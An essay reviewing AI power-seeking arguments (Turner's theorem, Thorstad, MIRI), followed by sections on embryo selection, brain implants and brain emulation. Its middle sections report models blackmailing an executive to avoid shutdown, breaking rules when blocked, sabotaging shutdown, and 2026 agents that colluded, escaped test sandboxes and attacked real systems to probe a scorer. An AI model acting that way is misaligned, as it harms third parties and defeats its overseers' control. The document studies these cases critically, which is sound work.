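In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each one, and always follows the best possible plan. They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the many different rewards it might have:

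POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

*R(s)* is the reward for being in *s*, and *V\*(s)* is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. *E* is the average over possible rewards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because power concerns what the agent can still bring about, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

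For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, which is 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to pick from, its power is 3/4.

A patient agent might have to choose between shutdown and a room containing two such states. Shutdown is its best choice only if shutdown has the highest of the three rewards. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one choice makes available all the futures that another does, or close copies of them, then under certain conditions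 it is the best choice for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards as the other is. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single future, avoiding it is the best choice under most shufflings.

The theorem describes agents that plan perfectly, although Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to agents that come close. It gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, whereas developers train systems towards particular goals. "Power" in the formula means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whether they are benign or harmful. Turner and colleagues also show that the best plan sometimes forgoes power because gaining it would be a detour. They conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

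### Thorstad and Gallow on the step from useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorem nor the informal argument establishes that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate. From weakest to strongest, they are that power would help an agent with almost any goal, that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise turn down a great deal of power when pursuing it would conflict too much with its other goals.

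Thorstad also objects to the theorem's way of counting. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between states and count sheep in each. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more futures than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour entering. Thorstad argues that either AI is easy to make safe, because engineers can lure it into Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In the second case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

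This seems to me a successful objection to the counting argument, but the original worry survives it.

An agent with a task in the outside world cannot do it from inside Dreamland or while switched off, so it has the same reason to avoid both. The case for instrumental convergence is therefore stronger when it starts from the demanding, long-lasting tasks that people want AI to do than from goals picked at random.

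The philosopher Dmitri Gallow started from random goals and found only part of what Bostrom had predicted. Rational agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. Gallow found no general lean towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. In Thorstad's summary of Gallow, getting rid of humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to deal with. Gallow uses the term "instrumental divergence" for the wider point that different goals also require different means. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that such criticisms don't remove the safety concern but do change what its defenders have to show. They need evidence about the goals that training actually produces, and about how far systems will go to achieve them.

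### Why training can produce the wrong goal

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by programming the goals directly. The resulting system may aim at something slightly different from what they intended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old example from a boat-racing game. Researchers wanted an agent to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 10 points and that a three-minute lap passes 30 targets, earning 300 points. Suppose also that three targets in a small bay reappear every ten seconds. A boat circling in the bay can hit all three 18 times in three minutes, earning 18 × 3 × 10 = 540 points. Training reinforces whatever earns more points, so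 the agent learns to circle. The real agent did much the same, hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finishing the race. Making the agent more capable would not have fixed the problem, because a better agent would have found the bay sooner.

An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a well-chosen reward, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

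Thorstad replies that such failures come mostly from very simple systems. Language models have absorbed much human moral thinking and have learned that instructions have limits. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. In a related point from 2018, Pinker found it implausible that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet foolish enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions.

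Both arguments show that a capable system would probably know what its makers meant, but not that it would act on that knowledge. A model that can pass an ethics test may still have learned to pursue a different goal.

### MIRI's case that the wrong goals are likely and lethal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has worked on this problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* combines the preceding steps into the starkest version of the argument. It puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene.

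MIRI argues that companies want AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, and that in a world full of surprises, only a system that keeps returning to its objective can finish them. The same persistence gives the system a reason to work around people who try to stop it, correct it or switch it off. On this view, engineers can't find and remove a separate "badness", because the machinery that makes a superintelligence work would also make it dangerous.

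The essay then argues that this persistence will probably serve the wrong objective. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to leave descendants, but it produced creatures who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were good guides to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for the goals their developers intended. It also expects that a system clever enough to find new ways of satisfying those stand-ins will no longer serve the intended goals. Developers can correct an ordinary system after it fails, but they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, because a single failure could be irreversible.

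To explain why the result would be lethal, MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a building site, which builders destroy without hating it. A superintelligence with some unrelated goal could use the energy and materials people depend on, and might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would do better to trade with us, because even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking the weaker one's resources, just as people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

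Much of the argument is persuasive about what could happen, but the 90% figure requires every step to be nearly certain. The evolutionary analogy is the weakest support for that figure. Developers constantly inspect their models and adjust unwanted tendencies before the next version, which natural selection could not do with the taste for sugar. MIRI would say that these adjustments reach only the surface, but that is an empirical question nobody has settled.

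The claim about having only one attempt also depends on how quickly AI improves. A commenter on *The Problem* asked whether its conclusion would change if researchers had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before obviously superintelligent ones arrived. In that time, they could study goals in systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet overpower anyone. If AI speeds up AI research only slightly, they might have much longer. A very fast intelligence explosion would leave them almost no time, so anyone who thinks one is likely has more reason to worry about AI systems' goals.

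### Controlled studies of misaligned conduct

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They placed each of 16 models in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the design as creating a conflict between the model's goal and the company's, or a threat to replace the model. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

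The researchers built the situation behind these rates to leave the models few other options, and the models may have noticed that it was contrived. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which includes a small replication of two of the scenarios, reports no harmful act in 48 runs with newer models. Some answers were incomplete, but those too were heading towards refusal. The replication can't show whether the models have become better behaved or have learned to recognise a famous test, and the paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

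In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by testing models on ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the prompts did not mention. They varied one condition at a time and ran every combination of model, task and condition three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took it in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

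The differences between conditions matter more for the theory than the overall rate does. Each row of the table covers 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
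| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Models rarely took a shortcut that gained them nothing, and they broke the rules most often when there was no other way to finish, as we would expect if they were reasoning instrumentally. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 found the official route blocked and took credits from another team without the required approval, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Telling the models that the stakes were high made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. When they repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced the shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

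Studies of shutdown also need careful interpretation. Some found that models often sabotaged attempts to switch them off in the middle of simple maths tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the task and to allow shutdown may simply be prioritising the task.

### Agents that left their test environments

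AI systems also caused real harm in 2026. In July, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company did not intend to release.

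METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents could already obtain the correct answers to their tests, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. According to OpenAI, the scorer in use did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

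This resembles the boat circling in its bay, except that these agents were capable enough to affect the outside world. OpenAI blames a mixture of cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt each other's goals. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Some agents stopped working on their own task and began gathering access and information that might help the group, and some accepted failure on their own task to help the group.

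Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will collect broadly useful resources, and here agents did so without anyone asking them to. Their final goal still seems to have been a high score, not survival or control. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for a system trying very hard to complete a task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls this kind of unsanctioned conduct "genie behavior".

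The agents' written reasoning is also relevant to the claim that moral understanding will keep AI systems safe. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Moral understanding evidently restrained some agents but not others, even though many of them were copies of the same model.

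The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, and they mistook real targets for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic saw "no evidence" of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That assessment is fair for the runs in which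 the models were mistaken, but less fair for Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real.

Something similar happened at Britain's AI Security Institute, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had deliberately provided internet access, had turned off some safeguards and had not told the agents what they must not do online. The problem also occurs outside cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report drew on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

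### What tests can show about more capable systems

A contrived test can show that a model is capable of something harmful and that some circumstances lead it to do it. With well-chosen comparisons, it can also show which circumstances matter, as the study of office shortcuts did. But it cannot show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The blackmail scenario left out most of the options a real employee would have, and in the cybersecurity tests the companies had removed protections their customers get. When OpenAI later reran its test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to break into infrastructure became up to 100 times rarer, or rarer still.

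Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, especially if the model can tell it is being tested. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse political power by watching them play a board game. A system with harmful lasting goals and enough foresight would behave well until it had a real chance of success, so its developers would learn little from good test results. If that is right, behavioural tests alone could not show that a superintelligence was safe, and developers would need other evidence, such as from methods for reading a system's goals from its internal workings.

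A weakness of the argument is that both good and bad behaviour fit it. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking in existing systems, and explains that these systems are probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be true, but people who hold this view should say in advance what would count against it. One candidate is behaviour that improves as models become more capable, even when they have good reason to think nobody is watching. Anthropic's three models fit that pattern, with the newest behaving best, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

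The OpenAI incident suggests the opposite, since the most capable agents there caused the most trouble. Cotra thinks it went "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Her estimate assumes that agents will keep becoming more ambitious and cooperating more with each other, as they recently have, and one incident is little to extrapolate from. She also observes, without relying on that assumption, that the agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on an automated scorer, and that agents that did try to hide from people would leave investigators much less to find.

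## Could enhanced humans keep up with AI?

AI systems may come to outperform people while pursuing goals that nobody intended. One response is to make people more capable, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. In 1993 he argued that it might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because it starts from minds that already work. In his 2014 book, Bostrom agreed that biological enhancement was feasible but thought machines had far more room to improve and would probably get further.

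Supporters of enhancement today mostly have other reasons. Elon Musk has described the long-term aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a "symbiosis" with AI that would keep people from being left behind. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that some kind of merger with machines was probably the best outcome, and he later co-founded a brain-interface company called Merge Labs. Others hope that smarter people could solve the alignment problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence and use the time to raise human intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote genetic methods of raising intelligence. AI alignment and human enhancement have been linked for more than a decade. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced an analysis of embryo selection that Carl Shulman had written with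 Bostrom while he was a research fellow at MIRI.

Enhancing people enough to keep up with AI is much harder than producing better alignment researchers. Enhanced humans would have to match AI's abilities, which keep improving. Alignment research might benefit from people only somewhat more capable than today's best researchers, as long as they arrived in time.

An enhanced person would also start with human feelings and loyalties, which a machine may lack. Vinge did not find this very reassuring. He thought evolution had left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

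### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants on a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is

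expected gain = E[max of *n* standard normal draws] × *s*

where *n* is the number of embryos and *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of their predicted IQs. A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of two such draws averages 0.56, and the highest of ten averages 1.54.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. The best of ten would then be expected to exceed the average by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points. The best of 100 would gain about 19 points and the best of 1,000 about 24, so going from ten embryos to 1,000 would only roughly double the gain.

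The result depends heavily on the 7.5. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, and embryos from the same couple have only about half the genetic variation found in the whole population. If a score accounts for a share *R²* of the differences in IQ between people, the spread among embryos is therefore roughly

s = 15 × √(R² / 2)

A spread of 7.5 requires an *R²* of 50%. By some estimates, a score that strong would capture nearly all the genetic influence on IQ. The table shows the gain from weaker scores.

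| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | Spread among embryos | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 points | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, assumed that the common variants in genetic scores could then explain at most 33% of the variance in intelligence, which gave an upper bound of 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos. The scores available at the time were much weaker. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that the top-scoring embryo would exceed the average by only about 2.5 IQ points. They also studied 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was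 the tallest in only about a quarter of these families, even though scores for height are far more accurate than scores for IQ.

### What companies offer in 2026

Predictors have improved since then. In 2024 the Guardian reported that the company Heliospect Genomics was promising prospective customers an average gain of more than six IQ points from ten embryos. To achieve that, by the formula above, its predictor would need to explain about 14% of the differences in IQ.

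The best-known seller in 2026 is Nucleus Genomics, an American company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including height, eye colour and intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos.

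*A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes a 14-point gap between a couple's embryos. That is larger than Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points, but it probably measures something else. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, the top embryo is only about 7 points above the average, which is the gain over choosing at random. A score that explained about 19% of IQ differences would produce such a gap.

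Even with a gain of 7 points, the chosen child would still score lower than a randomly picked sibling about three times in ten, if the IQs of siblings correlate at about 0.5. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because many couples do not get ten usable embryos and some embryos fail to develop after transfer. Part of a score's apparent accuracy can also come from differences between families, such as how parents raise their children, which don't help a couple choose between their embryos. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* adds that scores work best in populations similar to the one the original data came from. Companies can test their scores on adult siblings, but they have sold this kind of screening for only a few years, so nobody has yet followed the selected children to adulthood.

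### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought much larger changes might be possible if scientists could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm. A laboratory could choose the best embryo from a batch, grow eggs or sperm from its cells, and combine them with those from another selected embryo to make the next batch. Each round would take months or a few years instead of a human generation. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add nearly 58 IQ points if every round added the same amount, but the gain per round would shrink as the embryos came to share the same useful variants.

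Scientists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory, but doing so safely in humans is much harder. Cells can pick up mutations during long periods in culture, and eggs and sperm need the right chemical marks on their DNA as well as the right sequence. The scores may also be unreliable, because geneticists derive them from ordinary people and nobody knows whether the same effects would keep adding up in someone with a combination of variants no human has ever had.

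Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA without relying on chance to produce a good combination. It works best when a single gene has a large effect, as in some inherited diseases, but variants associated with intelligence usually have tiny effects. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 150 correct edits in one embryo. Scientists would also have to know which variants affect the brain, because many variants in a polygenic score merely tend to be inherited along with the ones that do. Each additional edit would also increase the risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

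The law is another obstacle. After He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Many countries ban the practice, and since 2015 US spending laws have prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to try it.

### Inequality, consent and eugenics

Many people object to selecting children for intelligence even if it works. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Defenders reply that rich parents also buy better schooling, and that governments could pay for screening as they pay for schools. This reply is reasonable while the gains are a few IQ points. It would be much weaker for repeated selection, where the first families to use it might gain an advantage that their descendants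 would inherit.

A child cannot consent to embryo selection or gene editing, but nobody consents to their genes. It is hard to say that selection harmed a child who would not otherwise have existed. A mistake in editing, however, could injure a person who would have been healthy without it.

The comparison with eugenics is historically the most serious charge against embryo selection, since twentieth-century governments sterilised people against their will in the name of improving the population. Supporters answer that parents now decide for themselves, but critics doubt that the choice would stay free for long. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. The public seems to distinguish between preventing disease and choosing traits. In *Public Attitudes,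 Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey of about 1,400 people, about 81% approved of screening for cancer risk and 77% of screening for schizophrenia, but support was lower for traits unrelated to disease.

### What brain implants do for patients

Embryo selection cannot enhance people who are already alive. Brain-computer interfaces might, and they have made impressive progress as medical devices. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words from a vocabulary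 of 125,000.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he read out sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99% of the words right. In everyday conversation, which was harder, he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct.

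Neuralink reported a faster result in October 2026. One participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery, with errors in 5.8% of words, according to *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026). The company had not published a full paper, so it was unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak, or whether the participant had chosen the words freely. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives figures for comparison.

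| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Implant used at home for 19 months (Card and colleagues) | 56 |
| Stanford implant, 2023, vocabulary of 125,000 words | 62 |
| Neuralink participant, first week | 75 |
| University of California, San Francisco implant, 2023, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

Only hundreds of people worldwide have these devices, according to ISPR's *Why brain implants are more than a sci-fi fantasy* (2026). In 2026 China became the first country to allow one onto the public market (Isaacs-Thomas, *ICYMI*, 2026). The device, called NEO, helps some people with spinal cord injuries to grasp objects. Neuralink had implanted its device in just over 30 people by November, when it announced FDA approval for a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that regulators usually want before a device goes on sale. Silverman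 stresses that the implant remains experimental and does not cure paralysis (*Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

None of this makes anyone more intelligent. The speech implant decodes the instructions that the brain sends to the mouth and throat after the person has decided what to say. It replaces a broken connection with one less than half as fast as ordinary speech. Someone who can talk would gain nothing from it, and even a perfect version would not help its user understand a difficult proof or notice a mistake in an experiment.

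### Could people merge with AI?

Supporters of merging expect later devices to do much more. ISPR reports that some of the industry's billionaire backers are betting on everyday consumer implants that give people "superhuman powers". Some argue that people fall behind computers because they communicate with them so slowly. Musk has often complained about how little information a person can enter on a phone with two thumbs.

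A faster connection between brain and computer helps only if the brain has more to send. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people act on about ten bits of information per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister predicted that a brain implant would have the same limit, and suggested that Musk could just use a telephone instead. The cursor control in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits per second, so implants can still improve before they reach that limit.

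Bostrom made a similar point about getting information into the brain. The eyes already deliver far more than anyone can take in, and the slow part is making sense of it. A device that did this for the brain would have to understand the material itself, and he thought building one would be about as hard as building a human-level AI, which engineers could then run on its own.

Supporters might answer that future implants could add memory or reasoning to the brain itself, which no known law of nature forbids. But this would require knowing how the brain represents ideas well enough to write new ones into it, and current devices mostly read movement signals from small patches of its surface. Even with better implants, a human and machine working together would think at human speed if the human had to approve each step, and a rival AI without a human partner would be faster. Letting the machine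 proceed without approval would avoid this delay, but the machine would then be making most of the decisions.

People have already teamed up with computers in chess. In 1993 Vinge recommended that tournaments admit such teams, to find out what the two could do together. For some years these teams beat computers playing alone, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament that included grandmasters with their own machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little and may make the team worse. Research is much broader than chess, and people still contribute a lot where AI is weak, such as in choosing problems and judging results. Partnership is valuable as long as that remains true, but people can work with AI through a keyboard as well as through an implant.

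Merging with AI might still help keep people in charge, even if they added nothing to performance. A company director can steer much more expert staff with a few instructions a day. But this works only if the staff are honest and willing to follow instructions, so the same arrangement with AI assumes that someone has already solved the alignment problem. Connecting an untrustworthy AI directly to a person's brain would give it a new way to influence the person meant to control it.

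### Twenty years to grow a researcher

A child whose embryo is selected in December 2026 would be born in 2027, could finish a first degree around 2049, and might complete a doctorate in the 2050s. Even if the growth of METR's time horizons slowed tenfold tomorrow, to one doubling every three years, the horizons would still lengthen about a hundredfold in two decades, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.

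Enhancing adults could in principle produce results sooner, but the methods are even less developed. Editing their genes would mean reaching billions of brain cells, and many of the relevant variants probably take effect while the brain is still growing. Existing drugs that improve attention or wakefulness have at best modest effects on healthy people.

For alignment research, the case for selection is stronger than the average gain suggests, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of exceptional people. In an ordinary group of 10,000 children, about 13 would have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the group's average by 7 points and left the spread unchanged, about 57 would. This is a benefit, but IQ is only one of the things that make a good researcher, and few of the 57 would choose to work on alignment. Some might build more powerful AI instead. The 57 would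 also be competing with AI systems that companies can copy in huge numbers.

Embryo selection can therefore help only if superintelligence is still decades away when the first selected children are conceived. Someone who expects it within ten years has little reason to rely on them unless governments delay it. Yudkowsky's proposal begins with a halt for this reason, but the halt would have to last at least twenty years and probably much longer. Others could work on alignment during those decades too. The argument for enhancement then depends on whether alignment is so hard that ordinary researchers would fail even with that time, while a modest number of abler people would succeed, and nobody has good evidence on this. Some people who want cleverer humans look to uploading instead, because a working copy of an adult researcher's brain would not need a childhood.

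## Could human minds be uploaded first?

If whole brain emulation, or uploading, worked, the uploaded mind would start with the original person's skills, memories and opinions, and its operators could speed it up or make a thousand copies of it. People who hope for this usually want it to happen before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, so that the first minds to surpass ours would be human.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is still the standard roadmap for uploading a mind. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match what a system does, from an emulation, which has to do it by the same internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary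 leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### Scan, model, run

The first step, scanning, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one, because no known method can image every synapse, the junction between two neurons, in a living brain. Customers therefore expect to be scanned only after they die. Costandi (2026) recalls in *Afterlife* that Sam Altman paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that planned to preserve brains within minutes of death for later uploading. Nectome still does not offer the service.

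Electron microscopes can already image synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on AI strategy, estimates that scanning one human brain would take about 190,000 of them a year. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to around twenty times its original size, so that cheaper light microscopes can image the synapses instead. The memo estimates that if engineers can combine this technique with faster optics, 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year, at a total cost of perhaps $4 billion.

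The second step turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and estimates how the cell behaves. The images of a human brain would be about 10^21 bytes, roughly half a million times the size of a list of the brain's connections. The software makes mistakes, and reviewers of one cubic millimetre of human brain spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts this work about eightyfold. That would still leave nearly four billion hours.

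The third step is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings that give it something to see, feel and do. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, using only a complete list of its parts and the rules for how they interact. This works if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old games console by tracking the bits in its memory and ignoring the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies change the large ones.

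Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, and the computing estimate depends on it more than on anything else. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a human brain running at normal speed, with the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier year is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

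| What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| Each neuron's firing | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048–2093 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

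Most people at the workshop expected the required level of detail to lie between neurons' firing and the concentrations of small molecules. The computing requirement varies ten-million-fold across that range. Even the figures for a single level are rough, since Sandberg and Bostrom's assumptions for firing neurons multiply to 10^19, not the listed 10^18. The earlier dates have also proved too optimistic, because reaching 10^18 would take about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost far more than $1 million.

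A worked example shows how much the simplest models depend on their assumptions. Suppose that a computer does some arithmetic only when a signal reaches a synapse. Then

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second × operations per signal

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by the memo's count, 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. If each neuron fires once a second on average and each signal takes ten operations to process, the total is

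86 billion × 2,000 × 1 × 10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^15

which about 26 H100 chips could manage. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron. With that number, ten signals a second and 100 operations per signal, the total rises 500-fold to 8.6 × 10^17. And if the computer updates all 170 trillion synapses a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived, the original 1.7 × 10^15 becomes 1.7 × 10^18.

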